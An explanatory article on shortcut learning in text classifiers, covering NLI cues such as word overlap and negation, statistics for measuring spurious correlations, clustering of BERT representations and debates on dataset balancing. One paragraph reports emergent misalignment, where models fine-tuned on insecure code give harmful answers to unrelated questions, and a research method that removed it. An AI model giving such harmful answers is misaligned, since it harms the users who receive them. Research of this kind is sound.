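# Spurious correlations and shortcuts in text classifiers, and how clustering hidden representations can expose them

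## Spurious correlations, text classifiers and clustering: the basic ideas

A text classifier is a model that assigns text to one of a fixed list of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Many classifiers score well on standard tests partly because they rely on surface features of the text, such as a particular word, that happen to accompany one label in the training examples. Their accuracy then falls on texts where the feature and the label don't occur together. The most studied cases come from natural language inference (NLI), in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label).

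*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example premise "The dog scared the cat". This premise entails "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". The two hypotheses consist of exactly the same words, and four of their six distinct words (the, dog, scared, cat) also occur in the premise. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words will be right about the first pair and wrong about the second. Changing how much overlap the classifier requires cannot help, because both pairs have the same overlap.

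A *cue* is a feature of the input that a model could use to guess the label. Here the cue is high *lexical overlap*, the degree to which two sentences share words. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in the dataset but does not follow from the task. A *shortcut*, or heuristic, is a rule that a trained model uses to predict a label from a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. This differs from plain overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones from the same source. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on those new examples, so only data with a different composition will expose the shortcut.

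### How BERT becomes a classifier

Much of the research on shortcuts in text concerns BERT, a language model from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its developers first trained it on books and Wikipedia, mainly to fill in words hidden from a passage. This stage, called pretraining, needs no labels. Fine-tuning then trains the model on labelled examples to make it a classifier for one task.

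Before a sentence pair enters the model, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a separator between the two sentences, and adds a special token, [CLS], at the start. In the smaller version of BERT, each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then recompute the vectors in sequence, and each layer can use the vectors of all the other tokens when it computes a token's new vector. A *hidden representation* is the vector that a layer computes for a token or for the input as a whole.

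Classification uses only the [CLS] vector from the last layer, called C. The one new component is a linear layer, which holds a vector of weights *w* for each label. A label's score is the product *w* · C, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With three NLI labels, this adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to a model of 110 million. Standard training (empirical risk minimisation) then adjusts all the weights, old and new, to minimise the average loss over the training set. The loss on an example is large if the correct label received a low probability. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. It becomes a summary during training because the new layer receives no other input.

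If two inputs have [CLS] vectors C and C′, their scores for a label differ by *w* · (C − C′), so vectors that lie close together in a cluster get similar scores. Vectors that lie far apart can also get the same scores if the difference between them is perpendicular to every label's *w*. Clustering can also be applied to vectors other than the last [CLS] vector. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that each of the twelve layers has its own [CLS] vector, and that the vectors of other tokens also carry information about the whole sentence.

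Far more capable models than BERT now exist, but similar classifiers are still used, largely because they are cheap. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-family models with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four tasks with fixed labels. The fine-tuned models matched or beat the larger ones, cost much less and responded faster.

Shortcuts persist in large language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from NLI test pairs, which leaves many of them hard or impossible for a person to label. On MNLI, a widely used dataset partly written by crowd workers, the systems that answer directly, including large language models, kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the same systems kept 14 to 29%. The one model that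 reasons before answering, Grok 4.7, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

### Measuring a correlation

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 sentence pairs, and for simplicity let each be either an entailment or not. The numbers are invented.

| | Entailment | Not entailment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Low overlap | 200 | 500 | 700 |
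| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Overall, 40% of the pairs are entailments. Among pairs with high overlap the rate is 200 out of 300, or 67%, and among the rest it is 29%. Overlap therefore carries information about the label, which in symbols is the condition

P(label | cue) ≠ P(label).

The strength of the association between a cue and a label is usually measured by the *odds ratio*. The odds are the number of cases with the label divided by the number without it, which is 200/100 = 2 when overlap is high and 200/500 = 0.4 when it is low. The odds ratio is therefore 2/0.4 = 5, where 1 would mean no association. Entailment is only 2.3 times as likely when overlap is high (67% versus 29%), so an odds ratio of 5 does not mean five times as likely. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the cue is, so a rare word can have a very large odds ratio but barely affect average accuracy.

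A model that used the shortcut of answering "entailment" for high overlap and "not entailment" otherwise would get 200 + 500 = 700 pairs right, or 70%, compared with 60% for always giving the more common answer. Its mistakes would all be *minority examples*, which are pairs whose label differs from the one that usually goes with their cue. Here, 100 have high overlap but no entailment, and 200 have low overlap but entailment. On a test made up only of those 100 high-overlap pairs, the model's accuracy would be zero.

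Real figures are similar, though less tidy. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which describes a system that searches for shortcuts automatically, uses a balanced sample of MNLI in which a third of the pairs were entailments. Among pairs whose sentences shared more than half their words (measured against the shorter sentence), 54% were entailments, with an odds ratio of 3.18.

### Which correlations are spurious

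Ravuru and Srivastava use the inequality above as their formal definition of a spurious correlation, but it is too broad on its own. In two datasets of film reviews, their statistical filter picked out groups of words such as "superb" and "excellent", with odds ratios averaging about 5 in each dataset, as strong as the invented overlap cue. These words accompany positive labels because they express approval, which the classifier is meant to detect.

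*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives a rough test for sorting the cases. A link between a word and a label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In the paper's example, a simple classifier gives large positive weights to "enjoyable", "masterpiece", "animated" and "spielberg". The first two words pass the test, but the other two reflect which films the reviewers happened to like.

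Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes the same point with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Half the sentences are about pizza and half about sushi, and a pizza sentence is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, where α measures how far praise favours pizza. With α = 0.5, three quarters of the pizza sentences are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label. But swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a sentence would not change its label, and among diners who prefer sushi, α would be negative and "pizza" would predict a negative label instead. Setting α to zero removes this correlation, but "delicious" still predicts praise. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is necessary for spuriousness but not sufficient, and that no statistic can replace knowledge of the task.

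Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise, because context can always reverse a word ("hardly amazing"). This standard has some merit for testing whether a machine understands language. It is less useful for diagnosing a classifier, because almost any word in any real dataset violates it to some degree, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that relying on "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately.

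Overlap and negation, the two best-known cues in NLI, differ from both "spielberg" and "masterpiece". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts cues by two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a label would change if something else replaced the cue. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. Negation scores high on necessity. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about the differential compounding over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But "not" is far from sufficient, as plenty of sentences contain it and contradict nothing. The same holds for overlap. A word-matching classifier is therefore wrong to predict the label from shared words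 alone, but a model that ignored them altogether would also do badly.

### A correlation in the data and a shortcut in the model

Showing that a dataset contains a spurious correlation doesn't show that a model trained on it uses that correlation, which needs separate evidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the rule "if all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, answer entailment" and 261 that contradict it. This imbalance made it plausible that models would learn the rule. To test whether they did, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a separate challenge set, HANS, in which the rule gives the right answer on only half of the examples.

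A model may make little use of a correlation that is present in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on the same MNLI data, then applied counterfactual edits, which are small changes that remove a cue from a text without changing the correct label. For three contradiction cues, the edits changed BERT's predictions but barely changed RoBERTa's. The cue with the highest odds ratio (10.01) was a word like "always" in the premise together with one like "never" in the hypothesis, and the test did not show that either model uses it. This is weak evidence that the models ignore the cue, because it occurs in only 1% of contradictions and removing it still lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average.

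Models with the same architecture and training data can learn different rules. Juneja and colleagues examined BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI that differed only in a random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Some models behaved as if word order did not matter, while others had learned rules that depend on sentence structure. Nobody could have predicted from counts in the dataset which models would learn which rules.

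### Clustering: k-means and Ward's method

We cannot tell from the dataset what a model uses, so one option is to look at the model's hidden representations. *Clustering*, which sorts items into groups of similar ones, is a way to do this without naming a suspect cue beforehand. The input is a list of vectors, usually without the labels. For example, it could be the [CLS] vectors of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with 768 dimensions. The output is then a group number for each pair.

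*K-means* looks for a given number of groups, k, that are as compact as possible. It tries to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its group, which is the average of the group's points. The usual procedure starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

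A small example of k-means uses five points on a line, at 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, with k = 2 and poorly chosen starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the point at 1 forms one group and the other four points form the second, whose centre moves to their average, 7.25. The point at 2 is now nearer to the first centre, so it joins the first group. The centres move to 1.5 and 9, and the procedure stops with a sum of squares of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. On more complex data, k-means can stop at a poor solution, so analysts commonly run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

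*Clustering*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, notes that the user has to supply k. The user can't choose k by minimizing the sum of squares, because the lowest achievable sum never rises as k grows and reaches zero once every point has its own cluster.

*Ward's method*, which Joe Ward published in 1963, builds groups from the bottom up. Every point begins as its own cluster, and each step merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the same sum of squares. For clusters of sizes *a* and *b* with centres a distance *d* apart, the increase is

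*ab* / (*a* + *b*) × *d*².

On the five points, joining 1 with 2 raises the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.5, and so does joining 8 with 9. Adding 10 to {8, 9} raises it by 1.5, and the final merger, of {1, 2} with {8, 9, 10}, raises it by 67.5. The output is a tree of all the mergers, and the user decides where to cut it. The jump from 1.5 to 67.5 strongly suggests two clusters, though vectors from a real model rarely show such a clear jump. The method never undoes a merger, so an early bad one stays in the tree. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that common software packages implement the criterion in different ways, so an analysis should name the package and the option used.

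With either method, the user also chooses which layer to take the vectors from, whether to use [CLS] or other tokens, and whether to extract the vectors before or after fine-tuning. These choices can matter more than the algorithm, because a cue may be much easier to detect in one layer than in another.

Inputs that a model treats alike tend to have similar hidden representations, so if a classifier relies on word overlap, text pairs with high overlap may well share a cluster whatever they mean. The texts in a cluster and the mix of their correct labels therefore give clues about which features the model uses.

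## Why classifiers learn shortcuts

A classifier can learn a shortcut only if some cue in its training data predicts the label. Some cues do so because of regularities in the world. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass in photographs, so an image classifier can do well by detecting grass. Other cues come from the way people write the examples. For the main NLI datasets, crowd workers received a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label, and many of them produced contradictions by negating the premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in such data, but not in text written under more natural conditions.

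### How writing habits bias a dataset

Gardner and colleagues model how such habits distort a dataset. They call a task that meets their strict standard, with no link between any single word and the label, a *competency problem*. With two equally common labels, every word would appear with each label half the time. Now suppose that a writer thinks up film reviews containing "amazing", half of them positive and half negative, but discards each negative one with probability *r* and thinks of another. For every 50 positive reviews, only 50 × (1 − *r*) negative ones remain, so the positive share is

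*p* = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5, two thirds of the reviews with "amazing" are positive. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the outcome resembles real datasets, not that people really write this way. Collecting more reviews from the same writers would not remove this imbalance, because the share would settle at two thirds, not a half.

To find biased words, they use a standard statistical test:

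*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p* is the share of those cases that have a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of chance fluctuations in *p*.

Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 examples of an invented NLI dataset with three equally common labels, and 500 of those examples are contradictions. Then *p* = 0.5, *p*₀ = 1/3, and the standard error is 0.0149, so *z* = 0.167 / 0.0149, or about 11. For a single unbiased word, a *z* above 2.3 would arise by chance 1% of the time. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, the predecessor of MNLI, and at that threshold about 280 words would look biased even if none were. Their correction for this raises the threshold to roughly 5, which is still well below the invented word's *z*.

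The standard error shrinks as *n* grows, so a large dataset makes small biases detectable. Suppose another word goes with contradiction 35% of the time, less than two points above the expected third. Its *z* is only 1.1 after 1,000 occurrences, but after 100,000 it is 11, the same as for the first word, even though the bias is a tenth as large. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their analysis on 24% of SNLI, far fewer words crossed the threshold, although the writers' habits were the same. A weak cue can therefore have a high *z*, so one should read *z* together with *p* or the odds ratio.

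Small biases can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 that had the lowest. The label's predicted probability was higher for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The high-*z* words included ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". Because the inputs were single words, the experiment does not measure how much a word like "near" matters inside a sentence.

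The *z*-test also treats the examples as independent, which is doubtful if a few people wrote most of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MNLI, where 380 workers wrote about 400,000 examples, and two smaller sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (84 workers) and CommonsenseQA (132 workers). They first fine-tuned BERT to predict who wrote each example. For the five most productive writers in each dataset, its F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MNLI.

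Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on writers whose work was missing from its training data. For five groups of less productive OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On MNLI, the differences ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5. Because some writers may ask harder questions, the researchers also moved 10 to 30% of a productive writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question datasets but barely changed on MNLI. Unfamiliar habits therefore probably explain much of the gap on the question datasets.

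MNLI may still contain writing habits that its workers share. If most workers negate the premise to create a contradiction, new workers will do so too, and the experiment cannot detect the habit. Gardner and colleagues similarly argue that recruiting more writers dilutes individual quirks but not shared habits.

### Why training favours easy cues

The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. If a cue is enough to reach 99% on most examples, those examples add almost nothing to the average loss and cause few further changes to the model during training. Geirhos and colleagues write that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes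 the same effect in language models, where recognising a familiar phrase lowers the loss even if the model has learned nothing deeper about the text.

The minority examples still have a high loss, and a model could reduce it by learning the feature that determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model may not do so even when that feature is perfectly reliable. Each of their artificial examples has a label of +1 or −1, a stable feature that always equals the label, a shortcut feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 features of random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such examples got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

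A short calculation shows why the shortcut gets ahead. If all weights start at zero, the first change to each weight is proportional to the feature's size times its average agreement with the label. For the shortcut feature this is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8, and for the stable feature it is 1 × 1 = 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) turns this comparison into a general condition. A simple model favours the shortcut if

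β_s (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the genuine feature, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious one agrees with the label. A cue that is right 75% of the time must therefore be more than twice as strong as the genuine feature to win.

In this setting, the shortcut keeps its early lead. When a linear model can separate the training examples perfectly, standard training moves towards the solution that separates them with the smallest weights. The shortcut feature is large, so a small weight on it is enough for about 900 of the 1,000 examples, and the model can memorise the other 100 or so by fitting their random noise. On new data, Puli and colleagues found that the model was about 90% accurate where the shortcut gave the right answer and about 30% accurate where it did not. Their proof requires a strong shortcut, few examples where it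 fails and many noise features, and it is hard to say how closely a real text dataset fits those conditions. But they also tried loss functions that rise again when a prediction becomes too confident, and these reduced the reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, as one would expect from their explanation.

Text has no obvious counterpart to a feature that is ten times as large, but some features are easier to compute than others. Checking for shared words, for example, is easier than working out who scared whom. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested it with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to tell the label. The networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced performance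 to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. With artificial data, Shah and colleagues found that networks relied on the simplest feature even when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and more complex features allowed 100%.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when a network will give up a simple cue. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length in bits is

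*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the length of the rule itself, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's poor predictions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a shortcut has *L* = 100 and *D* = 0.2, while the correct rule has *L* = 1,100 and *D* = 0. The shortcut gives the shorter description up to 5,000 examples, and the correct rule does so beyond that point. In experiments with coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated closely with the predicted ones (0.976).

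When the images also carried watermarks that predicted the label very well but took many examples to learn, networks with enough data switched from using the digit's shape to using this shortcut. The theory also suggests that pretraining helps because it makes the correct rule simpler to describe, but Marty and colleagues did not test this, since their networks were not pretrained.

### What a few counterexamples can do

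In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of pretraining on two tasks. For NLI, they fine-tuned models on MNLI and tested them on the HANS challenge set. For paraphrase detection, they fine-tuned models on the 364,000 question pairs in Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and tested them on PAWS-QQP, a challenge set of 677 pairs in which the two questions share most of their words but often differ in meaning. They trained every model for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with five random seeds. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and guessing would give about 50 on either challenge set.

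| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS-QQP. Tu and colleagues trace the gains to a few minority examples in the fine-tuning data. In MNLI they counted 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261, probably because they matched words differently.) The 727 pairs make up under 0.2% of the training set, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose almost no average accuracy.

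To test this explanation, they deleted non-entailment examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. The models also took longer to learn from minority examples. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when ordinary test accuracy levels off therefore tends to produce a model that relies more on the shortcut.

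QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples, pairs with exactly the same words but different meanings. They are also harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each challenge type, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS-QQP. HANS sentences follow a handful of templates and average 9 words, while PAWS-QQP sentences average 21 words and have a more complex structure.

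Training on several tasks helped with the paraphrase problem. When BERT learned QQP together with NLI datasets, its accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues deleted 228 of the counterexamples from QQP, accuracy fell to 38.2%, but deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Deleting the 727 counterexamples from MNLI had little effect. The additional tasks therefore seem to have helped BERT learn from the few counterexamples in QQP. These models learned something general from their exceptions, unlike the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues, which memorised its exceptions. Tu and colleagues do not explain why pretrained models avoid overfitting to the counterexamples.

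Some fine-tuning datasets may contain no counterexamples to a shortcut. Large language models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains this as shortcut learning, in which the model comes to rely on a broader factor that accompanies the insecure code. Its method for preventing this reliance removed all misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter coding model, which kept 98% of its performance on the fine-tuning task.

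### Should datasets be balanced?

Dataset builders could add counterexamples, or delete examples that fit the shortcut, until no cue predicts the label. How far they should go depends on which correlations count as spurious, and researchers disagree about that. The word "not" in NLI and the word "excellent" in film reviews are good test cases for this question.

Under the rule of Gardner and colleagues, both correlations are spurious. A third of the hypotheses with "not" should be contradictions, and "excellent" should appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones. This is reasonable for "not", because nobody can tell from that word alone whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, but much less so for "excellent", since people mostly use the word to praise things.

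Eisenstein shows how hard the rule is to satisfy, even in a toy language where reviews say only that a dish "was" or "was not" good or bad. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and 10% of both the positive and the negative reviews contain "not". Then "not" carries no information about the label, but 90% of the reviews with "excellent" are positive. Both words become uninformative only if half of all reviews contain "not", which is unrealistic.

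Eisenstein's own test counts a word as spurious if changing it should not change the label, as with "pizza". Deleting "not" or replacing "excellent" with "awful" can reverse the label, regardless of how common these words are in positive and negative reviews, so the test treats both "not" and "excellent" as legitimate features. It therefore cannot explain why researchers worry about "not" but rarely about "excellent", and Eisenstein acknowledges that singling out negation requires further justification.

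The probability of sufficiency, used by Joshi and colleagues, does separate the two. It is low for "not" but high for "the film is excellent", because adding that sentence to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. Joshi and colleagues also note that "not" correlates with contradiction for two reasons: the meaning of the word and the crowd workers' habit of negating premises. This seems to be the best explanation, and it implies that a model should use "not" without copying the workers' habit.

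Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that complete balancing is neither feasible nor desirable. They construct a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies Gardner's rule. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good". Balancing word pairs as well would only create the same problem with longer phrases, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave no information about the label. This is a strong argument against trying to remove every correlation, but not against removing a few harmful ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that partial balancing can improve generalisation.

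Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection is that people need default interpretations, because most texts leave out much of the context. A reader who sees only the word "excellent" is right to expect praise. For "not", they would keep the word's correlations and train models on more varied uses of negation, so that a model trained on "amazing" only in praise can still interpret "not amazing" correctly. But defaults can mislead. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or criticism. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". They suggest that models should be able to abstain in such cases. They also do not want models to have defaults based on social stereotypes, such as links between gender and occupation.

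An experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows that balancing works better for some cues than for others. They added "!!" to the end of some MNLI hypotheses as a meaningless cue, then trained RoBERTa-large only on examples with the cue, with all labels equally common. The model was about as accurate on examples without the cue as on examples with it. When they did the same with word overlap, the model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label during training. Recognising entailment takes different knowledge in the two groups. With high overlap, it may be enough to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, but with low overlap the model may need to know that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels does not teach the model this, so it also needs enough training examples from both groups.

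## Shortcuts in natural language inference

Most of the evidence on shortcuts in NLI comes from SNLI and MNLI. For most text classification datasets, people label existing texts, but for these two, people wrote sentences to fit labels they were given. This produced large datasets with mostly reliable labels, but it also left cues to those labels. Some cues are in the hypothesis alone, and others are in how its words match those of the premise.

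### How crowd workers wrote the examples

SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), takes its premises from captions of photos on Flickr. Workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers contributed to the 570,152 pairs.

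The photos solved a problem with earlier datasets, in which it was unclear whether two sentences were about the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same event, which is usually safe to assume when both describe one photo.

To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues showed about 57,000 pairs to four more workers each. At least three of the five people, counting the author, agreed on a label for 98% of the pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. The majority's label matched the author's for 91%, so wrong labels are not the main problem with SNLI.

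Captions describe simple visual scenes, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset of 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of spoken and written English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls. Only five of the genres occur in the training data, so a model can also be tested on genres that are new to it. Annotators again wrote one sentence for each label.

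Williams and colleagues looked for hypotheses written lazily, by only deleting words from the premise. They found that 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses were written this way, compared with 2.5% in SNLI. Other writing habits mattered more, and a classifier could detect many of them from the hypothesis alone.

### Guessing the label without the premise

A *hypothesis-only* model is a classifier trained to predict each pair's label from the hypothesis, without the premise. If the label depended only on how the premise and hypothesis relate, such a model should do no better than always predicting the most common label.

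Two groups tried this independently. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words but otherwise ignores word order. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that processes the hypothesis in both directions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

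| Test data | Most common label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The neural network was only slightly better than fastText, so individual words and short phrases seem to account for most of the effect. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

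PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ].

This is zero if the word and the label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The researchers added 100 to every count before the calculation to keep rare words off the top of the list. A word that occurs 10 times, always in contradictions, then counts as 110 contradictions out of 310 cases (35%), while one that occurs 5,000 times, always in contradictions, counts as 5,100 out of 5,300 (96%).

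| Label | Words tied to it | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, (at) least | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, first, because | Add a plausible detail or a motive |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Negate the premise, or describe something incompatible |

"Sleeping" appears in contradictions because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" probably does because so many of the photos show dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The example about the two dogs in the instructions uses "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailment and gives a purpose ("to catch a stick") in its neutral sentence.

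Pairs of words can predict the label even better. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" or "nobody has" was a contradiction. Phrases about intentions or things not visible in a scene, such as "waiting for" and "is winning", were associated with the neutral label.

Hypothesis length is also a cue in SNLI, and a weaker one in MNLI. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailments. This fits the habits in the table, since adding a motive makes a sentence longer and generalising tends to make it shorter.

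A classifier gains little from any single word. Among the five words most strongly associated with contradiction, the most frequent one appears in only 3.2% of contradictions in SNLI and 7.6% in MNLI. The hypothesis-only models must therefore combine many cues, so removing a few words from the data would do little to lower their accuracy.

### When hypothesis-only accuracy is legitimate

Poliak and colleagues tested their model on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label, though the reasons differed between datasets. One dataset, SPR, consists of statements about the participants in an event, such as whether they were sentient. The model reached 86.6% accuracy on it, compared with 65.4% for the most common label, partly because it could guess that "experts" are sentient and "the campaign" is not. Such guesses draw on knowledge about the world, but they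 still aren't inferences from a premise.

In another dataset, FN+, software generated the hypotheses by replacing single words, which often made the sentence ungrammatical when the replacement did not fit. Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that their model had labeled correctly, 50 of them entailed and 50 not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others. The model had apparently learned to use bad grammar as a cue for non-entailment.

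The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where people wrote hypotheses for a given label. The model's accuracy was about twice that of always guessing the most common label on SNLI and 57% higher on MNLI, compared with 32% higher on SPR. In five datasets, people only judged pairs that software had put together. On these, the model gained at most 6.5 points on the test data, and on three of them it gained nothing. This suggests that writing hypotheses for a given label is an important source of cues. But the three datasets without any gain have 10,000 pairs or fewer, so a neural network has much less to learn from, and Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend across the ways of building a dataset.

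### The "hard" subset

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models, which also see the premise, rely on these cues. They split the test sets into an "easy" subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" subset containing the rest. They then tested three leading models of the time. The best, DIIN, was 86.5% accurate on SNLI as a whole, but 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the MNLI genres it had trained on, it was 77.0% accurate overall, 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. The other two models showed similar or larger gaps.

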